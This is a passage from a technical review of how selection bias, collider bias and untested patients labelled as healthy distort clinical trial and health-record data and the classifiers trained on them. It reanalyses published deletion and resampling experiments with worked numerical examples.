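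FDA's separate recommendations for companies, *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025), advise them to enrol people who resemble the likely users of a drug in age, sex, race, place of residence and other illnesses. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025), a law firm's summary, confirms that the document does not require an action plan and highlights its advice to drop restrictive criteria from early trials before the final ones begin. For a classifier trained on trial data, dropping such criteria may matter more than enrolment goals. A trial could meet its goal for older patients by recruiting only the fittest, and the data would still misrepresent the link between age and death.

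### Who is seen, tested and diagnosed

Health records have no eligibility criteria, but a person has to reach care to have one. Weiskopf and colleagues list money, transport and distance among the factors that determine who does. In the US, insurance also matters, and people without adequate cover are more likely to have undiagnosed conditions. People who distrust doctors may avoid care for the same reasons they avoid trials. Sicker patients have more data in their records, so researchers who require a minimum amount of data will favor them. *Causal Inference via Electronic Health Records in the National Clinical Cohort Collaborative* (Butzin-Dozier, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as an excess of privileged patients with many illnesses.

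Patients who see a doctor can still have gaps in their care and records. Studies of US care have found lower rates of colon cancer screening among Black patients and biased cardiac assessment of women. *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records* (Perets, Stagno and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of five US health centres in which lesbian and gay patients had less cervical cancer screening than heterosexual and bisexual patients. Specialists may record diagnoses in their own field more completely than other doctors, so a patient who never sees a rheumatologist can have gout without a code for it. One hospital's records often lack care received elsewhere. When a patient stops appearing in the records, researchers may be unable to tell whether that person recovered or moved to another city.

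Healthcare use is a collider because illness, income, insurance and living near a clinic all increase it. Health records include only people who used care, and this restriction can link poverty to disease even where no link exists. Weiskopf and colleagues use gout as an example and conclude that records will make its association with low socioeconomic status look stronger than it is.

That conclusion depends on how much gout increases poor people's chance of getting care. Suppose that income has no effect on gout, and that 80% of healthy rich people and 95% of rich people with gout have a health record. If the figures for poor people are 40% and 80%, the records show an odds ratio of 1.7 between poverty and gout, because the poor people who reach the clinic are disproportionately those in pain. But if only 44% of poor people with gout have a record, because most cannot afford treatment, the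 odds ratio is 0.93 and poverty seems slightly protective. A disease with symptoms too severe to ignore is likely to produce the first pattern, and one with mild symptoms could produce the second.

Butzin-Dozier and colleagues compared two ways of handling this problem in research on Long COVID. One keeps only patients who used care often enough for a doctor to have noticed the condition. The other keeps everyone and estimates what would have happened if every patient had been seen. In simulated data, the first method produced a clearly biased risk ratio, while estimates from the second centred on the true value. The researchers then used real records to test whether patients taking a common type of antidepressant during covid-19 had less Long COVID afterwards. They found a protective association with both methods, and little sign of the expected collider bias from uneven monitoring.

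Evidence that bias explains differences between groups in health records is scarce. When Perets and colleagues reviewed research on bias in these records, they kept 116 studies and rejected 45 others that showed differences between groups but no evidence that bias caused them. If a hospital's records show more diabetes among poor patients, for example, poverty may raise the risk, healthy poor people may be missing from the records, or both.

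### When an untested patient counts as healthy

Doctors test only some patients, so developers must choose a label for the rest, and many choose "healthy". *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) uses sepsis to show how common this is. Many definitions of sepsis require a laboratory test such as a blood culture, so a patient who never had the test counts as negative. The paper uses "disparate censorship" to mean that testing rates differ between groups of patients, and "undertesting" to mean that they differ between patients at equal risk.

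If the test is accurate and doctors choose whom to test from the recorded features x alone, then

P(recorded as ill | x) = P(tested | x) × P(ill | x).

If two groups of 1,000 people each have 200 ill members, and doctors test 90% of the ill in group A but 60% in group B, the records will show 180 ill people in group A and 120 in group B. The true odds ratio between the groups is 1, but in the records it is 1.6. A classifier that uses group membership will rate members of group B as lower risk, and a doctor who relies on it will test them even less.

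Disparate censorship is a labeling error. It differs from selection because the missed patients are still in the table, labeled as healthy, which trains the classifier to predict that similar people are well. Deleting the same 20 and 80 patients would give an odds ratio of 1.5, slightly nearer the truth. The wrong labels also affect evaluation. If a developer sets aside some of these patients to check the classifier, a correct warning about an untested person with sepsis will count as a false alarm.

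Label errors and selection can occur in the same table and partly cancel each other out. Suppose that half the healthy people in group B never visit the hospital, while everyone else does. With correct labels, the odds ratio between group A and group B would be 0.5. Adding the testing rates above changes it to 0.88, which is close to the true value of 1 only by accident. If the hospital then improved its testing of group B and the developer retrained the model, the model would learn a more distorted link between group and disease.

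Unequal testing does not always make a classifier rank patients less accurately in one group than in another. Chang and colleagues worked out when it does, for a model that predicts disease from features that fully determine it. If two groups have the same distribution of features and the same risk for given features, a model that does not use group membership ranks patients equally well in both, though it can still underestimate everyone's risk.

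If one group has a higher average risk, the effect of undertesting depends on which group doctors undertest. In simulations with ten features, every patient with a risk score of at least 5 had the disease. The researchers then raised the score at which doctors would routinely test one group, from 5 up to 7. The gap in AUROC widened as the threshold rose for the higher-risk group, but it never exceeded 0.01 when the threshold rose for the lower-risk group, even with nearly all of that group's ill members labelled healthy. The lower-risk group contained few ill people, so few labels were wrong.

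A third possibility is that the disease presents differently in the two groups, as heart attacks can in women and men. If doctors require a higher risk before testing women, the women at highest risk still get tested and the classifier can rank them correctly. But if doctors look for symptoms typical of men, they may miss women at high risk and test others at low risk. The wrong labels then distort the classifier's ranking of women. In the simulations, the gap grew as the two groups' symptoms diverged.

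It is less clear how much this happens in real hospitals. Chang and colleagues compared 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of records from a Boston hospital. Black patients were significantly less likely to have several common tests, including blood cultures, chest X-rays and basic blood counts. The difference in testing rates suggests undertesting but does not establish it, because the comparison did not match patients on risk and nobody knows how many of the untested patients were ill.

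*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) simulates doctors' testing decisions using data from 5,301 intensive-care patients, with 13 features each. It hides some sepsis diagnoses according to an artificial testing rule modelled on a bedside score, so the simulated errors are known exactly. However, the original diagnoses came from a definition that counts untested patients as negative, so some of the labels treated as the truth may also have been wrong.

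A developer could avoid these wrong labels by keeping only patients who had the test, but this can introduce another bias. Doctors test people who have symptoms, and symptoms are a collider because they can have several causes. Keeping only tested patients therefore means selecting on a consequence of that collider.

### Collider bias in records of shoulder injuries

Ueland, Basnet and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias*, measured this bias in the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which cover more than two million people. They studied tears of the rotator cuff, the group of tendons around the shoulder, in patients over 35. Doctors usually need a scan to confirm a tear, and requiring a scan for the comparison patients too helps show that they have no tear. It also selects people with shoulder pain, because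 that is why people get shoulder scans. If the scan shows no tear, something else is probably causing the pain, and diabetes makes several other painful shoulder conditions more likely.

The researchers built three datasets, each with four comparison patients (controls) for every patient with a tear (case). One included only cases and controls who had a scan (2,632 cases). The other two did not require scans. The researchers found cases for one from diagnosis and procedure codes (8,482 cases) and for the other by searching doctors' notes (54,846 cases). The odds ratios below are adjusted for age, sex and race, and the one for body mass index (BMI) is also adjusted for type 1 diabetes.

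| | No scan required | Scan required |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with type 1 diabetes | 3% | 3% |
| Controls with type 1 diabetes | 1% | 4% |
| Controls with an earlier shoulder injury | 7% | 54% |
| Controls with arthritis | 1% | 9% |
| Average days of hospital use, controls | 11 | 39 |
| Odds ratio of a tear, type 1 diabetes | 2.1 to 2.2 | 0.92 |
| Odds ratio of a tear, 5 extra units of BMI | 1.10 | 1.10 |

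Type 1 diabetes roughly doubled the odds of a tear when cases were compared with ordinary controls, but the association disappeared when the controls had also been scanned. The share of cases with type 1 diabetes was the same in both comparisons, so the change came from the controls. Associations with type 2 diabetes also weakened. The association with BMI did not change, and obesity was about equally common in both sets of controls. The selection rule therefore distorted the associations with diabetes but not the one with BMI, which fits the theory that selection affects a feature only if that feature also influences the other reasons for having a scan.

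The paper's abstract reports a stronger result, an odds ratio of 0.75 for type 1 diabetes with scanned controls, which would mean that diabetes protects against tears. This figure comes from an analysis that dropped everyone without a recorded BMI, about a third of the scanned dataset. In the full dataset, the unadjusted odds ratio was 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.14), which is compatible with no association. Requiring a scan was the first round of selection, and dropping patients without a recorded BMI was the second. A third round, which kept only patients with genetic data, lowered the odds ratio to 0.60. Imputing the missing BMI values largely corrected the bias from the second round but could not correct the bias from requiring a scan.

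Ueland and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of the mechanism in real records, because they measured the same link under two selection rules in one hospital. The true odds ratio remains uncertain, however, and could be below 2, because some controls without a scan probably had diabetes that this hospital never recorded. These controls used the hospital for 11 days on average, against 42 and 28 days for the corresponding cases, and the researchers assumed that anyone without a diabetes code did not have diabetes. Only 7% to 8% of these controls had a diagnosis of any type of diabetes, compared with 8.9% of the US population, even though they were all over 35 and diabetes becomes more common with age. The researchers suggest requiring a scan for cases only, which would make the diagnosis of tears more reliable without filling the control group with people who have other shoulder problems.

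They did not train a classifier, but one trained on the scanned patients would give little weight to type 1 diabetes. That could be a mistake in a general practice, where most patients have no shoulder pain.

### A classifier for childhood obesity

A classifier trained on health records can also do better for disadvantaged patients. Campbell, Bose and Masino (2024), in *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, trained four kinds of model to recognise newly obese children in the records of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The features were 70 diagnosis patterns, such as asthma at the visit before the child became obese, plus age, sex, race and insurance. They split the data at random 200 times and averaged the AUROC.

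| Group | Children | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,554 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| On Medicaid or similar public insurance | 3,067 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Not on public insurance | 6,487 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Black | 2,417 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| White | 5,744 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Aged 2 to 4 | 2,426 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Aged 5 to 11 | 3,791 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Aged 12 to 18 | 3,337 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

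Black children made up a quarter of the dataset, and all four models ranked them more accurately than White children. The researchers say this is because the most useful features were more common among Black children. Almost half of the 851 children with an earlier asthma diagnosis were Black, and asthma was the most important feature in three of the four models. A group can therefore be a minority in the training data without getting worse predictions. However, these differences in performance do not show whether selection altered any association in the data.

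The researchers started with 49,694 pairs, each with one obese child and one matched control, and kept 4,777. Almost all the losses came from requiring a BMI measurement at two visits for both children in a pair, which favours families who see a doctor regularly. Controls also had to have a healthy BMI at both visits, so the dataset contains no controls who were overweight but not obese. Telling obese children from the rest is probably harder in an ordinary clinic, where many children fall in between.

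In the final dataset, 31.7% of the obese children and 18.9% of the controls were Black, an odds ratio of about 2.0. Some of this association must be real, since obesity is more common among Black children in the US. If the link between weight and regular visits was stronger or weaker in Black families than in others, requiring two measurements would have changed the odds ratio. Comparing it with the odds ratio in the original 49,694 pairs would show whether this happened.

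## Experiments that delete patient groups from seven public datasets

Nobody knows what the patients missing from real records would have added. Vukadin and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting chosen groups from the training data of seven public datasets and scoring the resulting models on a fixed test set. They wanted to show that a language model's medical knowledge could compensate for the deletions, so they compared it with six ordinary classifiers: logistic regression, a small neural network, a random forest, XGBoost, CatBoost and TabPFN.

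### The deletion rules

The July 2025 revision of the paper uses seven tables. The last column below gives the range of AUROCs that the six classifiers reached after training on a handful of patients from the unaltered data ("ten-shot" training). This range is a rough guide to how much a classifier can learn from each table.

| Dataset | Outcome to predict | Deleted from the training data | Ten-shot AUROC, unaltered data |
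|---|---|---|---|
| breast-ljub | Breast cancer returns | Patients under 50 whose cancer returned | 0.61–0.66 |
| diabetes | Diabetes | Diabetics under 50 | 0.69–0.76 |
| myocardial | Chronic heart failure | Women with a history of heart attack | 0.52–0.61 |
| bodyfat | Body fat above the mean | One group | 0.79–0.86 |
| indian-liver | Liver disease | One group | 0.62–0.71 |
| cdc-diabetes | Diabetes | Women with diabetes and men without it | 0.67–0.76 |
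| contraceptive | Use of contraception | Enough people to make one feature identical to the label | 0.54–0.59 |

Five of the rules remove a single group. In the diabetes table, for example, the rule removes only diabetics under 50. A classifier can still learn that high blood glucose goes with diabetes, because all the patients aged 50 and over remain, both with and without the disease.

The rules for cdc-diabetes and contraceptive are far more drastic. After the deletion, every man in the cdc-diabetes training data has diabetes and no woman does. If the diabetics have higher blood pressure than the rest, the data cannot show whether this is because they are diabetic or because they are men. The selection term in the formula is minus infinity for women and plus infinity for men.

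The breast cancer rule reduces the recorded recurrence risk for patients under 50 to zero. It removes no older patients, so their recorded risk remains correct. The paper says the rule makes models overestimate recurrence in elderly patients, but the error in the data affects only the younger group. A model too simple to treat the two groups separately could still get both wrong.

### How the six classifiers scored

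An earlier version of the paper covers four of the datasets. Its AUROCs after deletion are below, with the spread across repeated runs in brackets.

| Classifier | breast-ljub | diabetes | myocardial | cdc-diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.528 (0.076) | 0.755 (0.032) | 0.541 (0.077) | 0.624 (0.004) |
| Neural network | 0.567 (0.050) | 0.724 (0.046) | 0.561 (0.069) | 0.624 (0.003) |
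| Random forest | 0.522 (0.077) | 0.719 (0.052) | 0.599 (0.044) | 0.599 (0.024) |
| XGBoost | 0.525 (0.070) | 0.598 (0.092) | 0.538 (0.080) | 0.493 (0.016) |
| CatBoost | 0.525 (0.062) | 0.754 (0.031) | 0.550 (0.096) | 0.600 (0.020) |
| TabPFN | 0.517 (0.081) | 0.765 (0.032) | 0.498 (0.069) | 0.497 (0.015) |

The July revision barely changed the most important scores. In the revised results on cdc-diabetes, logistic regression scores 0.622, XGBoost 0.493 and TabPFN 0.501. On diabetes, logistic regression scores 0.758 and TabPFN 0.764.

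No classifier was robust or fragile on every dataset. TabPFN had the highest score of the six classifiers on diabetes but was no better than guessing on cdc-diabetes. XGBoost and CatBoost both build boosted trees, yet CatBoost scored about 0.16 higher on diabetes and 0.11 higher on cdc-diabetes. A classifier's model family is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a missing group, and the experiment does not show which settings caused the difference.

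### When one feature is identical to the label

A simple example may explain what went wrong on cdc-diabetes. Suppose that half the diabetics and half the healthy people in the test set are men, and that a model ranks every man as higher risk than every woman. If we pair each diabetic with each healthy person, the model correctly ranks the quarter of pairs with a diabetic man and a healthy woman, but misranks the quarter with a diabetic woman and a healthy man. The remaining half are pairs of the same sex, which only the other features can separate.

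If the model doesn't use those other features, the same-sex pairs are ties and the AUROC is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, about what XGBoost and TabPFN scored. If the model orders 75% of the same-sex pairs correctly, the AUROC is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625, almost exactly what logistic regression and the neural network scored. So logistic regression may have relied on sex as completely as XGBoost did when comparing a man with a woman, and still have ranked people of the same sex quite well.

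This would fit how the models work. After a tree splits on sex, its branches are pure and it stops, while a penalised logistic regression also uses other differences between the diabetic men and the healthy women, such as blood pressure and weight. Some of those differences are due to sex and not diabetes, which distorts the weights, but the weights are evidently still useful. Some trees in a random forest make their first split without sex as an option, which may be why the forest did better than XGBoost.

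The paper doesn't report scores separately for each sex, so this account remains a guess. It would be easy to check by scoring both models on women alone. If it is right, XGBoost should score close to 0.5 and logistic regression about 0.75.

Ordinary validation would not have revealed the bias. In the few-shot experiment, Vukadin and colleagues chose the settings of every classifier except TabPFN by cross-validation on the training data. If they did the same here, any model that had learned the link with sex would have scored a perfect 1 on the held-out folds. Cross-validation would then have given them no reason to choose a stronger penalty, even one that helped on the real population.

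However, a developer who counted diabetics by sex would spot the problem at once. A real table might come close to this pattern if its diabetics came from a veterans' hospital and its healthy comparison group from a maternity ward, but few people would train a classifier on it without noticing. The cdc-diabetes result is best read as a stress test of how a model behaves when a shortcut is perfect, which is more extreme than the imbalances documented in trials and health records.

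### When one group is missing

Five of the six classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.77 on the diabetes table, even though their training data included no diabetics under 50. One reason is that older people do have diabetes more often, so a model that exaggerates the link with age still gets many pairs right. Another is that the link between glucose and diabetes is still present in the data on older patients, and logistic regression applies it to younger ones too.

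XGBoost was the exception, at 0.598, perhaps because its trees stopped splitting once they had separated the under-50s. Few diabetics were left for training, since the whole table contains only about 268 and the test set and the deletion rule both remove some. This scarcity alone is unlikely to explain the low score, because XGBoost reached 0.709 in the ten-shot runs with very few diabetics. The imbalance between a few diabetics and a much larger number of healthy people could still have contributed.

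The predicted risks can be unusable here even when the AUROC is good. They are bound to be much too low for patients under 50, so a doctor who treated everyone with a predicted risk above, for example, 20% could leave a 35-year-old diabetic untreated even if the model ranked her above all her healthy peers. The experiment includes no calibration measure that would reveal this.

It also has no separate score for the under-50s, the only group whose records the rule distorted. The overall AUROC combines comparisons between two younger patients, between two older patients, and between a younger and an older patient. The deletion should hurt mainly the last kind, because it pushes young diabetics below healthy older people in the model's ranking. For XGBoost, it probably also hurts comparisons between younger patients. A hospital would need to know which of these effects had occurred, and the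 overall AUROC cannot separate them. If the model still ranked younger patients correctly, a lower threshold for that age group would recover much of its value; otherwise, no threshold would help.

The breast cancer rule is nearly identical, but all six classifiers scored between 0.517 and 0.567. The features in this table are less predictive to begin with, since ten-shot scores were no higher than 0.66 even on unaltered data. Without a strong predictor like glucose, a model has little to counteract a false link with age. If cancer actually returned more often in younger patients in this table, the deletion would have reversed the link as well as exaggerating it, and a model that learned the reversed link would score below 0.5 on many pairs.

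### Comparison with training on unaltered data

To say how much harm the deletions did, one would need the score of each classifier trained on the same table without deletions. The closest thing in the paper is the few-shot experiment, which trained the same classifiers on one, five or ten unaltered examples and tested them on everyone else. One-shot training must mean one patient of each class, since logistic regression cannot learn from a single class, so ten-shot presumably means 20 patients. These are the July figures:

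| Dataset and classifier | Ten-shot, unaltered data | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| cdc-diabetes, logistic regression | 0.718 | 0.622 |
| cdc-diabetes, XGBoost | 0.698 | 0.493 |
| cdc-diabetes, TabPFN | 0.733 | 0.501 |
| diabetes, logistic regression | 0.738 | 0.758 |
| diabetes, TabPFN | 0.758 | 0.764 |

CatBoost had the best ten-shot score on cdc-diabetes, 0.755, against 0.600 after deletion in the earlier version of the paper.

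This comparison is not a proper control, because the two columns differ in the number of patients as well as in the deletion. But having fewer patients should lower the ten-shot scores, so the comparison probably understates the harm from deletion. The mismatch makes the cdc-diabetes result stronger. The full table has 253,680 people, so unless the researchers used only a small fraction of them, every classifier scored higher when trained on about 20 unaltered respondents than on a far larger biased sample.

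The same reasoning undermines the reassuring result on diabetes. Logistic regression scored 0.539 with one patient per class, 0.706 with five and 0.738 with ten, and was still improving. With several hundred unaltered patients it would probably have scored above 0.758, so the deletion may have lowered its score by a fair amount. The result shows only that the biased data were about as useful as 20 random patients.

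The few-shot scores are also unstable. The neural network's ten-shot score on cdc-diabetes fell from 0.749 to 0.670 between the two versions of the paper, so differences of a few hundredths between the columns mean little.

The obvious remedy is a size-matched control, such as the random sample that Liu and colleagues used, though it would not be quite enough for the small tables. Removing young diabetics makes diabetes rarer in the training data, so a random sample of the same size would contain more diabetics than the biased one. A better control would delete the same number of diabetics, chosen at random from all ages. Under the selection formula, this leaves the link between age and diabetes intact, so any remaining difference in score would come from the distortion of that link in the biased sample.

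The missing control matters much less for cdc-diabetes. If half the people in the table are men, the rule deletes about half of the quarter of a million rows, which should hardly affect a logistic regression with a few dozen features. But the paper does not state how many patients any of the biased models trained on. This omission matters for TabPFN, which Liu and colleagues describe as designed for tables of up to roughly 10,000 rows. It must have been given either a small sample of the remaining respondents or a table much larger than it was designed for.

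### The heart attack rule

The deletion rule for the myocardial table does not fit the label that the models predict. The rule deletes women with a history of heart attack, which, according to the paper, biases models towards overestimating the risk of heart attack in men. But the models predict chronic heart failure, and everyone in the table is already a heart attack patient, so "history" presumably refers to an earlier attack.

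Taken literally, the rule selects patients by sex and past heart attack, not by outcome. Suppose that heart failure affects 30% of patients with an earlier attack and 10% of the others, regardless of sex, and that 40% of both men and women had an earlier attack. The overall risk is then 18% for both sexes. After women with an earlier attack are deleted, the risk is 18% for men and 10% for women, so sex seems to matter. Among patients without an earlier attack, the risk is still 10% for both sexes. A classifier that has a column for earlier attacks can learn the correct risks without using sex, provided that it can extrapolate to women with an earlier attack. Without that column, it would learn a false link between sex and heart failure.

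If the researchers did delete women with heart failure, the rule would be of the same kind as the one for diabetes. The paper's wording supports this literal reading, but its stated purpose makes sense only if the deleted condition was also the outcome. Only by checking the code could one tell which rule they applied. The scores are not very informative under either rule, because most classifiers did poorly on this table even with unaltered data, and the random forest scored higher after the deletion (0.599) than in the ten-shot runs (0.534 in July).

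### Total deletion and small tables

Every rule removes all of the targeted patients, which is a particular problem for trees. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented patients, a blood test is positive in 70% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, and 100 of the 500 patients under 50 are ill before selection. If selection removes 95 of those 100, the recorded risk for younger patients would be, on average, 4.2% with a positive test and 0.5% with a negative one, compared with true risks of 47% and 9%. Both recorded risks are far too low, but the risk is still higher with a positive test, so a tree that splits on the test can still rank younger patients correctly. If selection removes all 100, both recorded risks are zero, and splitting younger patients on the test no longer improves the tree's fit to the data.

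In practice, a tree might not make that split with only five patients either. But the example shows that deleting 100% of a group creates a different kind of problem from deleting 95%, partly because no patients remain to reweight. Real selection seldom excludes a whole group. Some young diabetics reach the clinic, and some Black patients join cancer trials. XGBoost's low scores may therefore overstate how badly boosted trees do on ordinary clinical data, and an experiment with only total deletions cannot show how quickly performance recovers as a few patients are added back.

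Partial links are common in research on medical images. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) imitates a problem found in chest X-rays, where models used chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease. In its training data, 95% of one subgroup and 80% of another follow a spurious link, but the test data contain no such link. If the ill and the healthy follow the link equally often, these shares correspond to very strong but finite odds ratios of 361 and 16. The paper also notes that some correction methods work best when every subgroup contains both positive and negative cases. Each deletion rule in the diabetes tables leaves at least one subgroup without positive or without negative cases, so those methods would be at a disadvantage.

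A more ordinary problem is that some of the tables are small. The breast cancer table, breast-ljub, has 277 patients. If a fifth of them formed the test set and 16 of those 55 had a recurrence, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.55 would be about 0.09. The reported spreads for this table run from 0.050 to 0.081, so the size of the test set could account for all of the variation. Averaging over many runs narrows the uncertainty for this table, but any conclusion about women with breast cancer in general still rests on 277 patients. Five of the six classifiers score within 0.011 of each other on breast-ljub, so their ranking is not worth interpreting. Most of the myocardial scores are not worth interpreting either.

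In the contraceptive table, ten-shot scores did not exceed 0.594 even on unaltered data, so a classifier that lost all ability to rank people would score less than 0.1 lower. The bodyfat table, with ten-shot scores of about 0.8 or more, leaves the most room to detect harm.

### Later versions of the design

Researchers have since filled some of these gaps. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) trains on unrepresentative samples of 14 public tables and one private medical table, which no language model could have seen in training. Unlike the deletion experiment, it also trains logistic and linear regressions on representative data, as an upper bound. However, its samples are biased in a different way. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026) explain in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* that for the diabetes table, it trains only on patients with normal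 blood glucose and then tests on the whole population. This selects patients on a feature only, so the model's difficulty is extrapolating to glucose levels it has never seen.

Langseth and colleagues themselves train on one population and test on another, such as heart disease patients from different recruiting cohorts. Such splits are more realistic than a deletion rule, but harder to interpret. If the model does worse on the new cohort, the training data may have biased it, or the disease may be harder to predict there. A fixed test set avoids this ambiguity. Langseth and colleagues also warn that scores based on a fixed cut-off, such as classing everyone with a predicted risk above 50% as ill, greatly exaggerate the gains from a correction when the share of ill people differs between training and test data. Deleting patients by outcome usually changes that share, so AUROC was a sensible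 choice for comparing rankings.

The largest successor is *INCONVENIENT* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 200 tables from many fields, 120 of them for classification. It replaces hand-written deletion rules with a procedure that distorts a chosen link by a chosen amount:

1. Half of each table becomes the test set and stays as it is. A logistic regression fitted to the other half gives each feature a reference weight.
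2. The researchers choose a feature and a target. They may want its weight to be up to five times as large, to shrink to as little as a fifth, or to change sign.
3. A formula scores each training row by how far it would push the weight towards the target. To exaggerate the effect of age, it favours older people who fell ill although the model gave them a low risk, and younger people who stayed healthy although the model gave them a high one.
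4. The highest-scoring rows form a first training set. The procedure adds more rows in small batches until a model fitted to them reaches the target, and discards the attempt if it never does.

This produces about 15,500 training sets, each with a bias of known direction and strength. For comparison, deleting 75% of the ill patients under 50 from the invented population raised the odds ratio for age from 2.67 to 10.67. Logistic regression weights are logarithms of odds ratios, so the deletion multiplied the weight for age by about 2.4, well within the benchmark's range.

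Rezaeimanesh and colleagues also measure harm directly by comparing each biased model with one trained on representative data from the same table. But the representative model trains on the whole training half, while the biased model often trains on only a small part of it. One way the researchers make the bias more severe is to lower the minimum size of the biased training set. Some of the measured harm must therefore come from having fewer rows, as in the earlier experiment.

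The benchmark also keeps only training sets that lower the score by at least 0.1. It is useful for comparing methods on hard cases, but it cannot show how often selection does serious damage, because the researchers removed the milder cases. Clinics also do not select patients by how far their outcomes differ from a logistic regression's predictions. A rule such as "no diabetics under 50" is crude, but a reader can judge whether something like it could happen.

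## Experiments on intensive-care records with a controlled link between sex and death

Researchers can also remove a chosen share of a group instead of all of it, so that some patients who contradict the false link remain. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues did this with the records of 30,680 intensive-care patients from about 200 US hospitals in the eICU database. They trained models on three regions of the country where they had made death in hospital look far more common among men, then tested the models on a fourth region where they had made it look more common among women.

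The model was a recurrent neural network, which reads a series of measurements in order. For each of the first 48 hours it received 14 readings, such as heart rate, temperature and glucose, along with the patient's age, sex, height, weight and admission diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues did not test logistic regression, boosted trees or any other tabular classifier, so the results are not direct evidence about those models.

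### The dropping rule

The researchers chose a target death rate for each sex in each region. Where the real rate was below the target, they dropped survivors at random until it was high enough, and where it was above the target, they dropped patients who had died. If τ is the real death rate and μ a higher target, the chance of dropping a survivor is

1 − [τ / (1 − τ)] × [(1 − μ) / μ].

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 men die and the target death rate is 80%. The rule drops 1 − (0.1/0.9) × (0.2/0.8) = 97.2% of the 900 surviving men, which leaves 25 survivors and 100 deaths, or a death rate of 80%. If 100 of 1,000 women also die and their target is 5%, the rule keeps all 900 survivors and drops 52.6% of the women who died, which leaves about 47. Sex and death were unrelated among the original 2,000 patients, but among those who remain, the odds of death are 76 times as high for men as for women.

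These are the targets that Zhang and colleagues set. The last column gives the odds ratio that each pair of targets implies.

| Region | Use | Patients | Real death rate | Target, men | Target, women | Odds ratio, men to women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midwest | Training | 10,985 | 9.4% | 80% | 5% | 76 |
| West | Training | 4,527 | 14.4% | 70% | 10% | 21 |
| Northeast | Training | 2,495 | 13.2% | 60% | 15% | 8.5 |
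| Not recorded | Validation | 1,846 | 12.7% | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| South | Test | 10,827 | 11.7% | 10% | 50% | 0.11 |

The paper's reported shares of men do not fit the rule in three regions. If men and women originally died at the same rate, the rule would leave a Midwest sample that is about 13% male, but the paper reports 35.7%. The reported shares for the West (57.6%) and the Northeast (51.2%) are also more than twice what the rule would produce, while the South's share is close to it. Either the paper misreports these shares or the link in the training data was weaker than the targets imply.

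### A reversed test set

Because the researchers also resampled the South, this is a harsher test than one on a fixed test set. If men and women in the South died at the same rate, a model that ranked every man above every woman and ordered 85% of same-sex pairs correctly would have an AUROC of about 0.68 among the region's original patients. The same model would score about 0.47 among the resampled patients. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a learned link reverses, as it might between two hospitals with different patient populations. It does not measure how well the model would do among ordinary patients in the South.

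The table below gives AUROCs on patients from the South after ordinary training, with settings chosen on held-out patients from the training regions. The last column gives AUROCs for a model trained on other patients from the South, resampled in the same way.

| Data | Trained on the other three regions | Trained on the South |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.879 | 0.852 |
| Resampled, sex hidden from the model | 0.766 | 0.886 |
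| Resampled, sex visible to the model | 0.652 | 0.896 |

The original regions were evidently similar, since a model trained elsewhere did at least as well in the South as a local one. After resampling, the local models still scored close to 0.9, so the altered patients were not inherently harder to rank. However, the South's own artificial link between sex and death raised these scores, and an ideal model would not use that link.

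The experiment has no size-matched control. Under the stated targets, the rule removes about half of the 18,007 training patients. The smaller training set could explain part of the fall from 0.879, but it cannot explain the difference between 0.766 and 0.652, because the sampling was the same whether or not sex was an input to the model.

### Why hiding sex helps only in part

Even if the column for sex is removed, a network can make a good guess at a patient's sex from height and weight. Suppose that 80% of the men but only 10% of the women among the 2,000 invented patients are taller than a certain height, and that height has no effect on survival. Before any records are dropped, 10% of tall patients and 10% of short ones die. Afterwards, 44% of the tall patients in the data have died, compared with 7% of the short ones. A model trained on these data without the column for sex will still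 learn to predict a higher risk of death for tall patients, and it will be badly wrong in a region where most of the deaths are among women.

When sex is hidden, the model learns less of the false link because height is an imperfect guide to sex. Its AUROC was 0.24 lower than the local model's when sex was visible and 0.12 lower when it was hidden. Deleting height and weight as well might narrow the gap further, but it would also discard information that doctors consider useful, and the hourly readings may also differ between men and women.

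Hiding sex made no clear difference when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with chest X-rays, using pneumonia as the outcome. Ordinary training scored 0.640 with sex hidden and 0.669 with sex visible, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated runs. A likely reason is that the X-ray itself shows the patient's sex.

### How the harm grows with the strength of the link

Zhang and colleagues tried only one set of target death rates in the intensive-care data, but in another experiment they varied the strength of a false link. They added an invented yes-or-no feature that disagreed with the outcome for 90% of patients in the South, and varied how often it disagreed in the training regions. With ordinary training, the AUROC in the South rose quickly as the link weakened, from 0.305 when the feature was wrong for an average of 10% of patients across the training regions to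 0.694 at 30% and 0.865 at 50%, where the feature carries no information on average. Unlike selection, adding this feature leaves the patients and their other features unchanged.

When the researchers chose the settings on validation patients for whom the invented feature was uninformative, the score rose from 0.305 to 0.678. The same approach helped much less with the link between sex and death, raising the AUROC from 0.766 to 0.778 with sex hidden and from 0.652 to 0.689 with sex visible. It requires a group of patients free of the bias, which a developer with a single selected table does not have.

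### Eight ways of training the network

If a link is stronger in some regions than in others, a training method could in principle use that variation to detect that the link is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary training with seven methods that use the differences between regions. The table gives their AUROCs in the resampled South, again with settings chosen on the training regions.

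| Method | How it trains the model | Sex hidden | Sex visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | Minimises the average error over all training patients | 0.766 | 0.652 |
| GroupDRO | Minimises the error in whichever region has the highest error | 0.776 | 0.657 |
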